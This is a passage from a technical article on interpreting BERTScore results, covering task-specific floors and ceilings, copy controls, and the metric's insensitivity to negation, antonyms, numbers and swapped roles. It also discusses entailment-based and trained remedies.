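| Random web sentences | The texts share more than ordinary language |
| Different documents from the same field | They share more than the field's vocabulary and format |
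| Different documents on the same narrow question | They share more than a subject |
| The system's own input, copied back as its answer | The system brought the text closer to the reference than its input was |

### Different papers on the same question

*BioEVAL*, the bioengineering benchmark mentioned at the start, shows how much the floor rises as texts become more closely related. Ye and colleagues scored pairs of abstracts from different articles. Their measure resembles BERTScore but matches whole sentences instead of tokens. The program gives each sentence one embedding, pairs it with the most similar sentence in the other text and computes F1 in the usual way. A second model then estimates how likely the matched sentences are to contradict each other, and the program lowers the score accordingly:

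score = F1 × (1 − average probability of contradiction)

| Relation between the two articles | Pairs | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different subfields | 20,710 | 0.222 | 0.086 |
| Same subfield, different research questions | 2,724 | 0.301 | 0.109 |
| Same research question | 436 | 0.430 | 0.114 |

The floor almost doubles between the top and bottom rows, though every pair consists of two different studies. These values can't serve as BERTScore floors because the measure uses different embeddings and includes a contradiction penalty, which averaged 0.162.

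Ye and colleagues say they scored all 23,653 pairs of 218 abstracts (218 × 217 / 2), but the rows of the table add up to 23,870. That is one fewer than the 23,871 pairs among 219 texts. One article was in the dataset twice, so the researchers probably excluded its pairing with itself but counted its pairings with all the others twice. The 217 extra pairs make up less than 1% of the total and can hardly have changed the averages.

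One pair from the bottom row scored 0.500. Both articles are about cells that "remember" mechanical conditions, but one reports experiments on stem cells and the other proposes an explanation of how cancer spreads. Ye and colleagues conclude that scores in this range may reflect a shared subject rather than the findings of a particular article.

A stricter floor can change how we judge a system. In one example, the small model Gemma-3-4B generated an abstract for an article from the same group, and it scored 0.38. The score is well above the 0.222 for different subfields but below the average for other articles on the same question. The generated abstract also reverses a main result. It describes cells grown on soft surfaces as more prone to form scar tissue, whereas the original found that soft surfaces suppress this tendency.

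The highest subfield average for generated abstracts, 0.72, is clearly above all three floors. But a single abstract that scores 0.50 is well within the spread of the bottom row. An average over 20 abstracts varies much less than a single score. If the abstracts are independent, its spread is about 0.114/√20, or 0.025. Ye and colleagues therefore warn against treating the spread of individual pairs as the expected spread of a model's average.

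### Copying the input

A system that works from source material can score well by repeating it. The obvious control is to score the source material itself as if it were the system's answer.

*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) applied this control to a question-answering system that adds passages from a knowledge base to the model's prompt. The score was the share of correct names that appeared in the answer. On 510 questions, ten models averaged 0.265 without the passages and about 0.92 with them. But a verbatim copy of the passages scored 0.964, which was higher than all ten models by 0.022 to 0.067. The models supplied a correct name missing from the passages only three times in 11,360 observations.

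O'Hare calls the 0.964 a copy ceiling but stresses that it is a reference point, not an upper bound. It works as a floor for interpreting a score. A result below it doesn't mean the system is useless or failed to reason. For example, if the passages state that project A uses module B and that module B needs component C, a model must combine the two facts to work out that project A needs component C, but a copy of the passages gets the same credit for naming component C. In a separate study of 114 questions, O'Hare found a gain of 0.27 in answer quality, which an LLM judge rated on a scale from 0 to 5.

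O'Hare's measure is a form of recall and doesn't penalize length, so copying everything is the best strategy. With BERTScore, a long copy would lose precision, and the default model cuts off everything after the first 510 tokens. The copied text should therefore be about as long as a normal answer. Ajith and colleagues did this by copying the title and abstract of one paper chosen at random from the model's input. Copying the paper most similar to the reference would give a higher floor, but a real system couldn't identify that paper without seeing the reference.

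### The position formula

With a floor f and a ceiling c, the position of a system's average score s is:

p = (s − f) / (c − f)

A system at the floor has a position of 0, and a system at the ceiling has a position of 1. The position is negative if the system scores below the floor and greater than 1 if it scores above the ceiling. A position of 0.5 means that the system's BERTScore is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, not that the system got half of the ideas right.

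As long as all three scores come from the same setup, it makes no difference whether they are raw or rescaled. Rescaling divides both s − f and c − f by 1 − b, so their ratio stays the same.

Averaging the floors, ceilings and system scores across items and then computing one position is safer than averaging the items' positions. Suppose one item has a floor of 0.85, a ceiling of 0.95 and a system score of 0.90, and another has a floor of 0.89, a ceiling of 0.90 and a system score of 0.92. Their positions are 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. Averaging the values first gives a floor of 0.87, a ceiling of 0.925 and a system score of 0.91, for a position of 0.73. The second item distorts the average of the positions because its floor and ceiling are only 0.01 apart.

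### Predicting papers in PreScience

In the main text-generation task in PreScience, a model predicts a paper's title and abstract from those of the paper's "influential references", an average of about three earlier papers that were especially important to it. A program then compares the predicted title and abstract with the real ones. The test used about 5,000 papers posted between October 2024 and September 2025.

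One of the real papers describes how to find a direction in a language model's activations that indicates whether a question is unanswerable. Its six references deal with question answering, unanswerable questions and how models represent truth. From these, GPT-4o predicted the right subject but the wrong contribution, a framework for detecting and correcting false assumptions in questions.

The last column of the table below gives GPT-5's rating, from 1 to 10, of how similar the texts are to the real ones. None of the models is current, but the table is unusually useful because it includes two floors and a ceiling.

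| Text compared with the real title and abstract | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random paper from the same category | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
| Random influential reference | 0.19 | 0.18 | 4.31 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 4.03 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.24 | 0.18 | 3.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.23 | 4.71 |
| o3 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 5.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 5.64 |
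| GPT-5.2 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 5.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 5.04 |
| Paraphrase of the real title and abstract | 0.71 | 0.70 | 10.00 |

The table doesn't give the BERTScore settings, but the values are almost certainly rescaled. Raw scores from RoBERTa-large average about 0.83 for random pairs of sentences, so a raw score of 0.14 would be implausibly low for two AI abstracts. If the researchers used the default English setup, the raw precision was about 0.855 for random papers from the same category, 0.874 for GPT-4o and 0.951 for the paraphrases.

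With papers from the same category as the floor, GPT-4o's position on precision is (0.25 − 0.14) / (0.71 − 0.14), or 0.19. The same calculation with other floors gives:

| Floor | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-5 precision | GPT-5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random web sentences (0) | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Random paper from the same category | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Random influential reference | 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.06 |

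GPT-4o's predictions score about a third of the way from floor to ceiling if the floor is random web sentences, but only about a tenth of the way if the floor is a copied reference. GPT-5's precision is lower than the copied reference's, so its position on the second scale is negative.

### What the positions correct, and what they leave wrong

The positions show that a precision of 0.14 is no better than that of a random paper from the field, and that even the best predictions are far closer to the floor than to a paraphrase. These differences are much harder to see on the raw scale, where all the scores would fall within a range of about 0.1.

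But the judge ranks the models differently from BERTScore. GPT-4o has higher precision and recall than GPT-5, yet the judge gives it a lower score (4.71 versus 5.64). In 14 of the 15 possible pairs of the six OpenAI and Anthropic models, the model with the higher precision has the lower judge score. Normalizing can't resolve this conflict because, like rescaling, it keeps the systems in the same order.

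GPT-5 was rating its own predictions along with the others, so it wasn't a neutral judge. Ajith and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 papers with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. GPT-5 still scored higher, but by 4.65 to 4.53 instead of 5.66 to 4.74. A gap of 0.12 in a sample of this size could be due to chance. The second comparison therefore gives little evidence that GPT-5 is much better, but it doesn't support BERTScore's ranking of GPT-4o above GPT-5 either.

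Length probably explains part of the disagreement. Ajith and colleagues also report ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without other words in between. Its precision and recall divide the length of this sequence by the length of the candidate and of the reference, so recall divided by precision shows how long the candidate is relative to the reference:

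| Model | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | Approximate relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 1.5 |

These ratios are approximate because they come from rounded averages, but GPT-5's texts seem to have been substantially longer than the real ones, and GPT-4o's about the same length. The extra details in a longer prediction can lower precision even if the central idea is right. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5 had lower precision than Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though, by the same calculation, Opus's texts were only about 8% longer than the real ones and Sonnet's were about 29% longer.

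The more basic problem is that a floor and a ceiling help readers interpret a metric's scores but don't change what the metric measures, which may not be what the researchers care about. When the institute Ai2 announced its PreScience benchmark, it cautioned that two abstracts can share a lot of vocabulary while describing fundamentally different work. A BERTScore value's position between the floor and the ceiling has the same weakness.

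### Who wrote the paraphrases

The ceiling in PreScience comes from paraphrases written by a language model rather than human authors. The command that produces them uses GPT-5, according to Ai2's *PreScience* code repository. GPT-5 is also the default judge and one of the systems being tested.

The paraphrases stayed close to the originals, even though the prompt called for "another title and abstract that another author could have written" about the same findings and allowed changes to the structure. Their ROUGE-L recall was 0.56, so on average more than half of the original's words reappeared in the same order. For the predictions, recall was between 0.14 and 0.18.

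Two teams that made the same discovery independently would almost certainly write less similar abstracts. Suppose such pairs had a precision of 0.45, and we used that as the ceiling instead of 0.71. With papers from the same category as the floor, GPT-4o's position would rise from 0.19 to 0.35, although its predictions would be the same. GPT-5's position would stay at 0 whatever the ceiling, because its score is at the floor.

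The judge's perfect 10.00 is also less informative than it looks, because the judge's scale uses a paraphrase as its example of a 10. The high score doesn't seem to depend on GPT-5 favoring its own writing, since Claude Opus 4.5 gave the paraphrases 9.79.

Even a ceiling based on independent discoveries wouldn't show how well anyone could do at this task, because the same earlier papers could have led to many different projects. To find that out, researchers would have to give human experts the same references and score their predictions. Without those scores, GPT-4o's 0.19 shows how far its texts are from a paraphrase, but we can't tell how they compare with an expert's forecast.

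### How errors in the floor and ceiling affect the position

The position depends on three estimates, and each has some error. If the errors are small and independent, the standard error of p is approximately:

SE(p) ≈ √(SE(s)² + (1 − p)² SE(f)² + p² SE(c)²) / (c − f)

An error in estimating the floor or the ceiling matters most when the system's score is near that bound. Its effect also grows as the floor and ceiling get closer together.

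In PreScience, the floor and ceiling are far apart, and the sampling errors are small because the averages cover thousands of papers. The reported 95% intervals for the BERTScore averages round to ±0.00. If rounding to two decimals were the only source of error, GPT-4o's precision would lie between about 0.18 and 0.21 of the way from the floor to the ceiling. Choosing a different floor or ceiling changes this position by much more.

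Small studies give less precise positions. In the invented example from the previous section, two clerks' summaries of ten council meetings gave a ceiling of 0.893, with a standard error of about 0.006. If a system's summaries of the same meetings average 0.880 and summaries of different meetings average 0.860, both with that same standard error, the system's position is 0.020 / 0.033, or 0.61. The standard error of the position is 0.22, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 1.05, and the system could be close to the floor or as good as the clerks.

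The three errors often aren't independent, because the same references appear in all three averages. In that case it is better to bootstrap the references, recomputing s, f, c and then p from each sample. As with the ceiling, pairs that share a text should stay together in each repetition. This matters for the 436 pairs of *BioEVAL* articles on the same question, which come from only about 219 abstracts. If the floor's interval overlaps with the ceiling's, scores on the task hardly separate equivalent texts from others, and p is best left out.

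### Comparing positions between tasks

Although positions in every task run from 0 to 1, positions from different tasks are comparable only if the tasks' floors represent the same relation between texts, and their ceilings do too.

In the previous section's council example, paraphrases of one clerk's summaries averaged 0.95. If 0.95 were the ceiling instead of 0.893, the system's position would fall from 0.61 to 0.020 / 0.090, or 0.22. This is close to GPT-4o's 0.19 in PreScience, which also uses a paraphrase ceiling. Someone who compared the 0.61 with the 0.19 would conclude that the council system was three times as good, but most of the difference comes from the choice of ceiling.

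Two tasks can differ in difficulty even when their floors and ceilings are estimated from the same kinds of pairs. A council summarizer has all the information it needs in its input, while a model in PreScience has to predict what researchers did next. A score's position between the floor and ceiling is therefore most useful for comparing systems on one task, or one system before and after a change.

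Even then, a change in the system's input may call for a new floor. When Ajith and colleagues gave GPT-5 all of a paper's references, about 35 on average instead of 3, its score from the judge rose from 5.62 to 6.89. They attribute this mainly to the additional context. But the larger set might also contain papers closer to the real paper, which would raise the score a system can get by copying. A new copying control would measure any such increase.

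### What to report

A useful report lets readers recalculate the position and judge whether the floor and ceiling suit the claim. For the council system, the core of it could be:

> The system's summaries of ten council meetings had an average BERTScore F1 of 0.880 (RoBERTa-large, layer 17, no idf, no rescaling, one reference per summary). Summaries of different meetings of the same council averaged 0.860 (the floor), and two clerks' independent summaries of the same meetings averaged 0.893 (the ceiling). The system's score was therefore 0.61 of the way from the floor to the ceiling, with a 95% interval from 0.17 to 1.05.

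Zhang and colleagues' software prints a settings code that covers most of the details in the first sentence, but not the number of references or any truncation. Authors should also give precision and recall if the two differ noticeably, as they did for GPT-5. The description of the ceiling should state who wrote the equivalent texts, what the writers had seen and who checked the pairs. For a generated paraphrase, it should include the model and the prompt. If the system works from source material, authors should also report the score of a copy of the source.

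The averages should come with a few complete pairs of texts. Authors can avoid picking flattering ones by fixing a rule in advance, such as printing the system outputs at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the score. The highest-scoring floor pair is also worth printing, because it shows how high two texts can score on BERTScore without being equivalent. In PreScience, a reader who sees GPT-4o's framework for false assumptions next to the real paper can tell what kind of error the model made, which they couldn't learn from a position of 0.19.

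## Differences in meaning that the score misses

If a council decides to close a bridge, a summary saying that the bridge will open can still get a higher BERTScore than a correct summary that uses different words from the reference. Errors in negation, opposites, numbers and who did what to whom all have this effect, for related reasons.

### Why one wrong word barely moves the score

Suppose a candidate copies a 20-token reference except for one wrong token, whose best match has a cosine of 0.85. If the other 19 tokens match perfectly, the average is (19 + 0.85) / 20 = 0.9925, so the error lowers the score by only 0.0075. In a 100-token text, it would lower the score by 0.0015. With a real model, the drop is usually somewhat larger because the wrong token also changes the vectors of its neighbors.

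More generally, if k of n tokens are wrong and each has a best match of w, the copy scores:

1 − k(1 − w)/n

Suppose a correct paraphrase of the same reference scores 0.95. With n = 20 and w = 0.85, a copy with six wrong tokens still scores higher, at 0.955. The copy scores lower than the paraphrase only once it has seven wrong tokens.

A wrong word often has a high cosine similarity to the correct one because opposites and different numbers fit the same contexts. For example, a sentence can say that a fare rose or fell, by 5% or by 50%, with no other words changed.

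Leaving out a word can lower the score even less than changing one. If the candidate drops "not" from the reference and the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.85, recall falls to 0.9925. Precision stays at 1 because every remaining word has a perfect match, so F1 is about 0.996. Idf weighting doesn't help much, since it gives a common word like "not" less weight than names and technical terms.

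Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, measured the cost of single errors. They took about 1,000 English machine translations, checked them by hand, and damaged them in 35 different ways, one at a time. If r is the reference, t the original translation and t′ the damaged one, the sensitivity of a metric S is the average over all examples of:

(S(r, t) − S(r, t′)) / (S(r, t) − S(r, empty text))

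A value of 1 means that the error costs as much as deleting the whole translation. The results for BERTScore with RoBERTa-large include:

| Change to the translation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| All letters in lower case | 0.33 |
| Spaces inserted around punctuation | 0.26 |
| Statement negated | 0.21 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.15 |
| Pronoun of the wrong gender | 0.067 |
| Wrong number | 0.044 |

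BERTScore gave the damaged translation a lower score in 98% of the cases with critical errors. But writing everything in lower case reduced the score more than seven times as much as a wrong number did. This is probably largely because BERTScore averages over tokens, and lower case can affect many tokens while a wrong number affects one or two.

### Negation

An Arabic tweet about starving people ended with a wish that God *not* forgive someone. Twitter's translation left out "not" and turned the curse into a blessing. Saadany and Orăsan (2021) use this example in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* to show that a translation can be almost perfect word for word and still convey the opposite feeling. Negation can be even less visible in Czech, where it is often only a prefix. In *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025) give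 two sentences about a man called Jan that differ only in the verb, which is "chodí" if he goes to work and "nechodí" if he doesn't. They expect the two sentences to get a high similarity score, though they didn't measure it.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested longer texts by asking language models to write the conclusions of 81 published medical meta-analyses from the abstracts of the underlying studies. In a second condition, the researchers first negated the factual claims in all the abstracts, and the models wrote conclusions that matched the false evidence. Three LLM judges then compared each conclusion with the published one and scored it from 0 to 5.

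| Model | BERTScore, sound evidence | BERTScore, negated evidence | Judges, sound evidence | Judges, negated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 3.16 | 1.01 |
| o4-mini | 0.835 | 0.840 | 2.79 | 1.19 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 2.72 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.840 | 0.845 | 2.72 | 1.03 |

The conclusions from negated evidence had a higher BERTScore in five of the seven configurations, the same score in one, and a lower score only for Gemini. The standard errors are about 0.01, so none of these differences means much. The judges' scores fell by more than half in all seven.

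This doesn't isolate the effect of negation, however. Conclusions that the models wrote without any abstracts also scored between 0.830 and 0.850, so BERTScore hardly separated any of the conditions. If these are raw scores from RoBERTa-large, they are all close to the 0.83 that random English sentences receive. Measuring a task floor might have shown, before anyone negated the evidence, that BERTScore was not very informative about these conclusions.

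### Antonyms and sentiment

Saadany and Orăsan took 100 restaurant reviews and changed one word in each, once harmlessly and once so that it reversed the sentiment. For a review that calls a restaurant's pizza the best, for people who like a thin crust, the scores were:

| Change | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| "crusted" to "layer" | 0.90 |
| "best" to "worst" | 0.86 |

The order is right, but 0.86 is a high score for a review with the opposite verdict. Reviews with reversed sentiment averaged 0.85 overall. For each of the three metrics in the study, the average scores for harmless and critical changes differed by at most 0.03.

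Real translations can differ from their references in several ways at once, which makes the scores harder to interpret. In one tweet, the reference expresses an "amount of happiness" and the translation an "amount of anger", yet the translation scored 0.89. In another, the reference begins "Sweetie like clouds" and the translation begins "My love is like clouds". The annotators accepted this translation, but it scored 0.52, well below the wrong one.

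The researchers translated 1,400 English tweets into another language and back. The average BERTScore fell steadily as the number of sentiment errors rose, while the average METEOR score hardly changed. Among translations of Arabic and Spanish tweets, those with the right sentiment averaged 0.08 higher on BERTScore than those with a critical error. BERTScore can therefore pick up sentiment errors in a large sample even when it is unreliable for single texts.

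### Numbers

Numbers are a problem for BERTScore even when nothing else in the sentence changes. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three sentences that say revenue increased by 3.56%, by 4% and by 40%. The first two increases are close, while the third is ten times the second. But the score was higher for 4% and 40% (0.9764) than for 3.56% and 4% (0.9639).

The tokenizer splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", and "56" has no counterpart in the sentence with 4%. By contrast, 4 and 40 are each a single token, and the sentences containing them are otherwise identical. The score therefore depends partly on how a number is written. Huang and colleagues also think greedy matching pairs 4 with 40 because they share a digit.

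To test this on a larger scale, they altered numbers in sentences from financial tweets, news and company filings. Some changes were random, such as raising or lowering a percentage by up to its full value. Others followed rules, such as adding a decimal place or moving a date. An easier test checked whether BERTScore rated the version with the closest number as more similar to the original than the version with the most distant one. A harder test compared changes in two different sentences and checked whether the smaller change got the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time.

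| Test | BERT, random changes | BERT, rule-based changes | FinBERT, random changes | FinBERT, rule-based changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one sentence | 92.1% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 84.3% |
| Changes in two sentences | 67.3% | 48.2% | 67.7% | 48.6% |

FinBERT is a BERT model further trained on financial documents. Using it made almost no difference, so training on financial text alone doesn't seem to teach a model to judge the magnitude of numbers.

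The accuracy of about 49% on the harder test probably exaggerates the problem. The test bases the right answer on the absolute difference between the numbers, so a change from 1,000 to 1,100 counts as larger than one from 2 to 20. Some rules also leave the quantity unchanged, such as the one that turns "110 million" into "0.11 billion". The definition of numerical distance appears to ignore units. If so, a metric would be marked wrong for correctly treating the two as equal. The easier test is fairer, but BERTScore still got about one in six of its rule-based cases wrong.

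### Swapped roles

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words. If each word had one fixed vector, every token would have an identical counterpart and the BERTScore would be 1. Replacing BERTScore's greedy matching with optimal matching would give the same result, because both pair "Florida" with "Florida" without checking whether the word plays the same role in each phrase. Only contextual embeddings can lower the score, because "Florida" gets a somewhat different vector after "from" than after "to".

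The example comes from PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs. In many of the pairs that are not paraphrases, the two sentences differ by swapped words. Zhang and colleagues used PAWS to test whether BERTScore gives true paraphrases higher scores than false ones. They measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5. For comparison, they ran the same test on ordinary question pairs from the website Quora.

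| Metric or model | AUC on Quora questions | AUC on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| CharacTER (character edits) | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F1 with idf | 0.777 | 0.693 |
| BERT trained on Quora questions | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT trained on Quora questions and PAWS | – | 0.831 |

BERTScore did better on PAWS than every other metric without paraphrase training, and most of the others fell much further, some almost to chance. The contextual embeddings evidently contain useful information about who did what to whom. Still, the F1 version lost more than a quarter of its lead over chance, and it would score a false paraphrase higher than a true one about 31% of the time.

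BERT did worse than chance on PAWS when it was trained only on ordinary questions, probably because it had learned that sentences with the same words are usually paraphrases. When its training data included swapped pairs, it reached 0.831. The same kind of model can therefore learn to detect swapped roles much better than cosines between its tokens can.

### Small errors in a close copy

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, show how strongly the result depends on shared wording. For each German sentence they had a faulty machine translation and two correct English ones. A person had written one of the correct translations independently and had produced the other by editing the machine's output. For a sentence about women in Burkina Faso, the three texts were:

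| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Machine translation | Women in Burkina Faso are branded as witches, usually some common social features. |
| Edited version | The same sentence with "who" added before "are branded" and "have" added after "usually" |
| Independent translation | Women declared as witches in Burkina Faso usually have several common characteristics. |

When the independent translation was the reference, BERTScore rated the edited version above the machine translation in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error. The second test used the same three texts, but with the edited version as the reference, so the independent translation should have scored higher than the machine translation. It did in only 44% to 50% of cases for six of the seven error types, and in 73% for untranslated words. BLEU was less accurate in both tests, scoring below 50% in the first and below 13%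 in the second.

Accuracy in the harder test rose with the number of errors, as would be expected from the dilution formula. A few mistakes in a close copy lower the score less than the different style of a correct translation does.

Hanna and Bojar also found that BERTScore often misjudges function words (small grammatical words, such as those in question tags). On a separate set of test sentences, it was right every time about words with several meanings but only 43% of the time about function words. For example, one faulty candidate for the reference "You're crazy, aren't you?" is "You're crazy, or?" The percentages are rough because some categories had only a handful of examples.

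In the same study, the researchers also took sentences from English learners' essays and corrected some of the errors in each. BERTScore correctly gave lower scores to sentences with more remaining errors. But sentences with five errors still averaged 0.812 after rescaling, while pairs of correct translations in the Burkina Faso data averaged 0.587. The learners' sentences came from the same original as their references and shared its style, which evidently outweighed the errors.

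### Testing with altered pairs

A practical ceiling is estimated only from good pairs, so it cannot show whether texts with a serious error score lower. A floor estimated from unrelated documents cannot show this either, because those documents don't copy the reference, whereas a text with a serious error can copy most of it.

In the invented council example, the floor was 0.860 and the ceiling 0.893. Suppose a system copies a clerk's summary word for word, except that it reports that the bridge will stay open. If this text scores 0.99, its position is (0.99 − 0.860) / 0.033, or 3.9, on a scale where the clerks' summaries average 1.

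A better test uses three texts: a reference, a correct paraphrase, and a copy of the reference with one change in meaning. The metric passes if the paraphrase scores higher than the altered copy. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) includes thousands of such cases. In one, the reference is "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase replaces "economies" with "markets", and the altered copy replaces "will" with "won't".

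BERTScore passed 65% of the tests based on translation data, and 61% of those with an error in content rather than grammar or spelling. In one failure, the altered copy called President George W. Bush "she" and scored 0.982. The correct paraphrase scored lower, at 0.980, because it moved a phrase and replaced "called for" with "demanded".

The 98% that Karpinska and colleagues found is compatible with these results because their test was easier. They compared a translation with a damaged version of the same translation, so both were about equally far from the reference in wording. In Chen and Eger's test, the false text had the advantage of sharing more wording with the reference. *ACES* (2023), a large collection of correct and incorrect translations, points to similar difficulties. On 24,457 examples of mistranslation, BERTScore had a Kendall-like τ correlation of 0.318, so it ordered about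 66% of the pairs correctly. BLEU had −0.227, so it scored the wrong translation higher more often than not. On errors that take world knowledge to detect, BERTScore had 0.030, barely better than guessing.

Which test is more realistic depends on the system. A system that edits existing text, or that may have seen the references in training, can easily produce a near-copy of the reference that contains an error. A system that writes from scratch is less likely to do so, but a damaged version of its own text is still a useful test.

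Researchers can make such pairs from their own references by changing one number, name, negation or role at a time. They should report the results separately for each kind of change, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind. They should also read the altered texts, since automatic changes sometimes leave the meaning intact or produce nonsense.

### Entailment models as a remedy

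An entailment model reads two texts together and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A researcher can match the vectors from a model trained this way, as before, or use its probabilities directly.

The first way helped a little on ordinary translations, as described earlier, but there is no sign that it solves the problem here. Chen and Eger tested MoverScore with a BERT model trained on entailment, and it did worse than BERTScore with an ordinary RoBERTa-large. The two metrics also differ in model size and matching method, so this isn't a clean test of the training. The second way worked much better:

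| Metric | Altered copies, all errors | Altered copies, errors of content | Correlation with human ratings of ordinary translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 33% | 27% | 0.380 |
| MoverScore, BERT trained on entailment | 48% | 47% | 0.567 |
| BERTScore | 65% | 61% | 0.620 |
| BLEURT, trained on human ratings | 75% | 80% | 0.708 |
| Entailment probability, RoBERTa-large | 85% | 92% | 0.451 |
| Entailment probability, DeBERTa-large | 87% | 92% | 0.439 |

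The entailment models passed more than 90% of the tests on numbers, names, pronouns and negations. They were close to chance on spelling and grammar, and agreed with human ratings of single translations much less than BERTScore did. An entailment model is therefore better used alongside BERTScore than in place of it.

Chen and Eger tried this by rescaling both measures to run from 0 to 1 and taking a weighted average:

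combined score = w × entailment score + (1 − w) × BERTScore

With w = 0.2, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings rose by a relative 4% or so, and its accuracy on altered copies rose by a relative 24% or so, from 65% to roughly 81%. Averaging BERTScore with another similarity metric brought little or no improvement. The best weight for summaries was 0.8, so the weight has to be chosen for the task. The rescaling depends on the highest and lowest scores in the batch, so the floor and ceiling have to come from the same batch or use the same fixed limits.

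### Contradiction penalties

Equivalent texts should each follow from the other, so it makes sense to test both directions. Chen and Eger averaged the two probabilities. *BiCon-Gate* (2026), a method that checks whether a rewritten chat message keeps its meaning before a fact-checker uses it, applies a stricter rule:

entailment = min(p(A entails B), p(B entails A))

contradiction = max(p(A contradicts B), p(B contradicts A))

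Suppose A is "The bridge will close on Monday for repairs" and B is "The bridge will close." The probability that A entails B might be 0.98, while the probability that B entails A is only 0.10. The average of 0.54 looks like partial success, but the minimum of 0.10 correctly indicates that the texts are not equivalent. *BiCon-Gate* combines these two values with the cosine between sentence embeddings, so a rewrite must also stay close to the original in general content.

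It isn't clear that penalizing contradiction adds much once a metric rewards entailment. Chen and Eger compared five formulas, three of which combined entailment with other probabilities. For translations, the plain entailment probability in both directions worked well overall. For summaries with references, subtracting the probability of contradiction worked best. Such a penalty can also be too weak, as with the *BioEVAL* abstract that reversed a main result and still scored well above the lowest floor.

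Entailment models also have weaknesses. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), a study of medical question answering, reviews evidence that they learn shortcuts, such as treating the word "no" as a sign of contradiction. BERT models also tend to mistake contradictions for agreement when the texts share many words, and these are the cases where BERTScore needs supplementing. Entailment models have trouble with long documents too, because most of their training data consists of single sentences. Splitting the documents into sentences doesn't reliably fix this. In Chen and Eger's test of summaries against their source documents, it lowered accuracy from 72% to 53%.

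### Separate checks of numbers

Huang and colleagues suggest combining embeddings with an explicit comparison of numbers, but they did not test this. The simplest version would extract the numbers from both texts, convert them to the same units and flag any that differ. It would catch the change from 4% to 40% and accept "0.11 billion" for "110 million".

However, it would miss numbers in the wrong place. For example, it would accept the wrong answer to the Greek exam problem about candies because both of its numbers occur in the official solution. The program also has to identify what each number refers to, which is again a question of roles. An entailment model can take this into account because it processes the whole sentence, which may be one reason Chen and Eger's models did so well on altered numbers.

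### Training a metric on negation

The last approach is to train the metric itself on the errors it misses. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, did this with a small version of BLEURT, which reads both texts and predicts a quality score. They assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them negated and half paraphrased, and added human ratings of translations so that the metric wouldn't forget other errors. They called the result NegBLEURT. On the sensitivity scale of Karpinska and colleagues, it compares with the larger BLEURT-20 and with BERTScore as follows:

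| Change to the translation | BERTScore | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement negated | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Wrong number | 0.044 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Pronoun of the wrong gender | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

With NegBLEURT, a negation lowers the score almost as much as deleting the translation does. Sensitivity to opposites also improves, probably because some of the training pairs contained them. Sensitivity to numbers hardly improves, and NegBLEURT is less sensitive to gender than the other two. Its score also barely changes when all the words of a sentence are shuffled (0.05, compared with 0.46 for BLEURT-20). The small model was already insensitive to swapped words before this training, so its size may be part of the reason.

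Anschütz and colleagues also trained a sentence-embedding model on the negation data. Its sensitivity to negation, measured by the cosine between two sentences, rose from 0.14 to 0.65, so cosine similarity can separate a statement from its negation if the training pushes the two apart. However, the model's average score on search tasks fell from 43.1 to 36.1. A search engine should usually return texts on the right topic whether they affirm or deny a claim, and the training had made the embeddings of those texts less similar.

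## Whether the score can tell that two texts share an idea

A copy of a text with one word changed can mean the opposite of the original and still get a high BERTScore. Two texts can also express the same idea but get a low score because they share few words. This matters when checking whether a language model predicted a discovery or whether a research proposal repeats an existing paper.

### What counts as the same idea

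Two texts share an idea if the problem, the proposed mechanism and the claim in one correspond one to one with those in the other, whatever the wording. The mechanism is how the proposal would solve the problem, and the claim is the stated result. The two pricing proposals mentioned at the start share an idea in this sense. Drivers correspond to households, the rush hour to the early evening, and the road charge to the higher electricity price. The claim in both is that people who can wait will do so.

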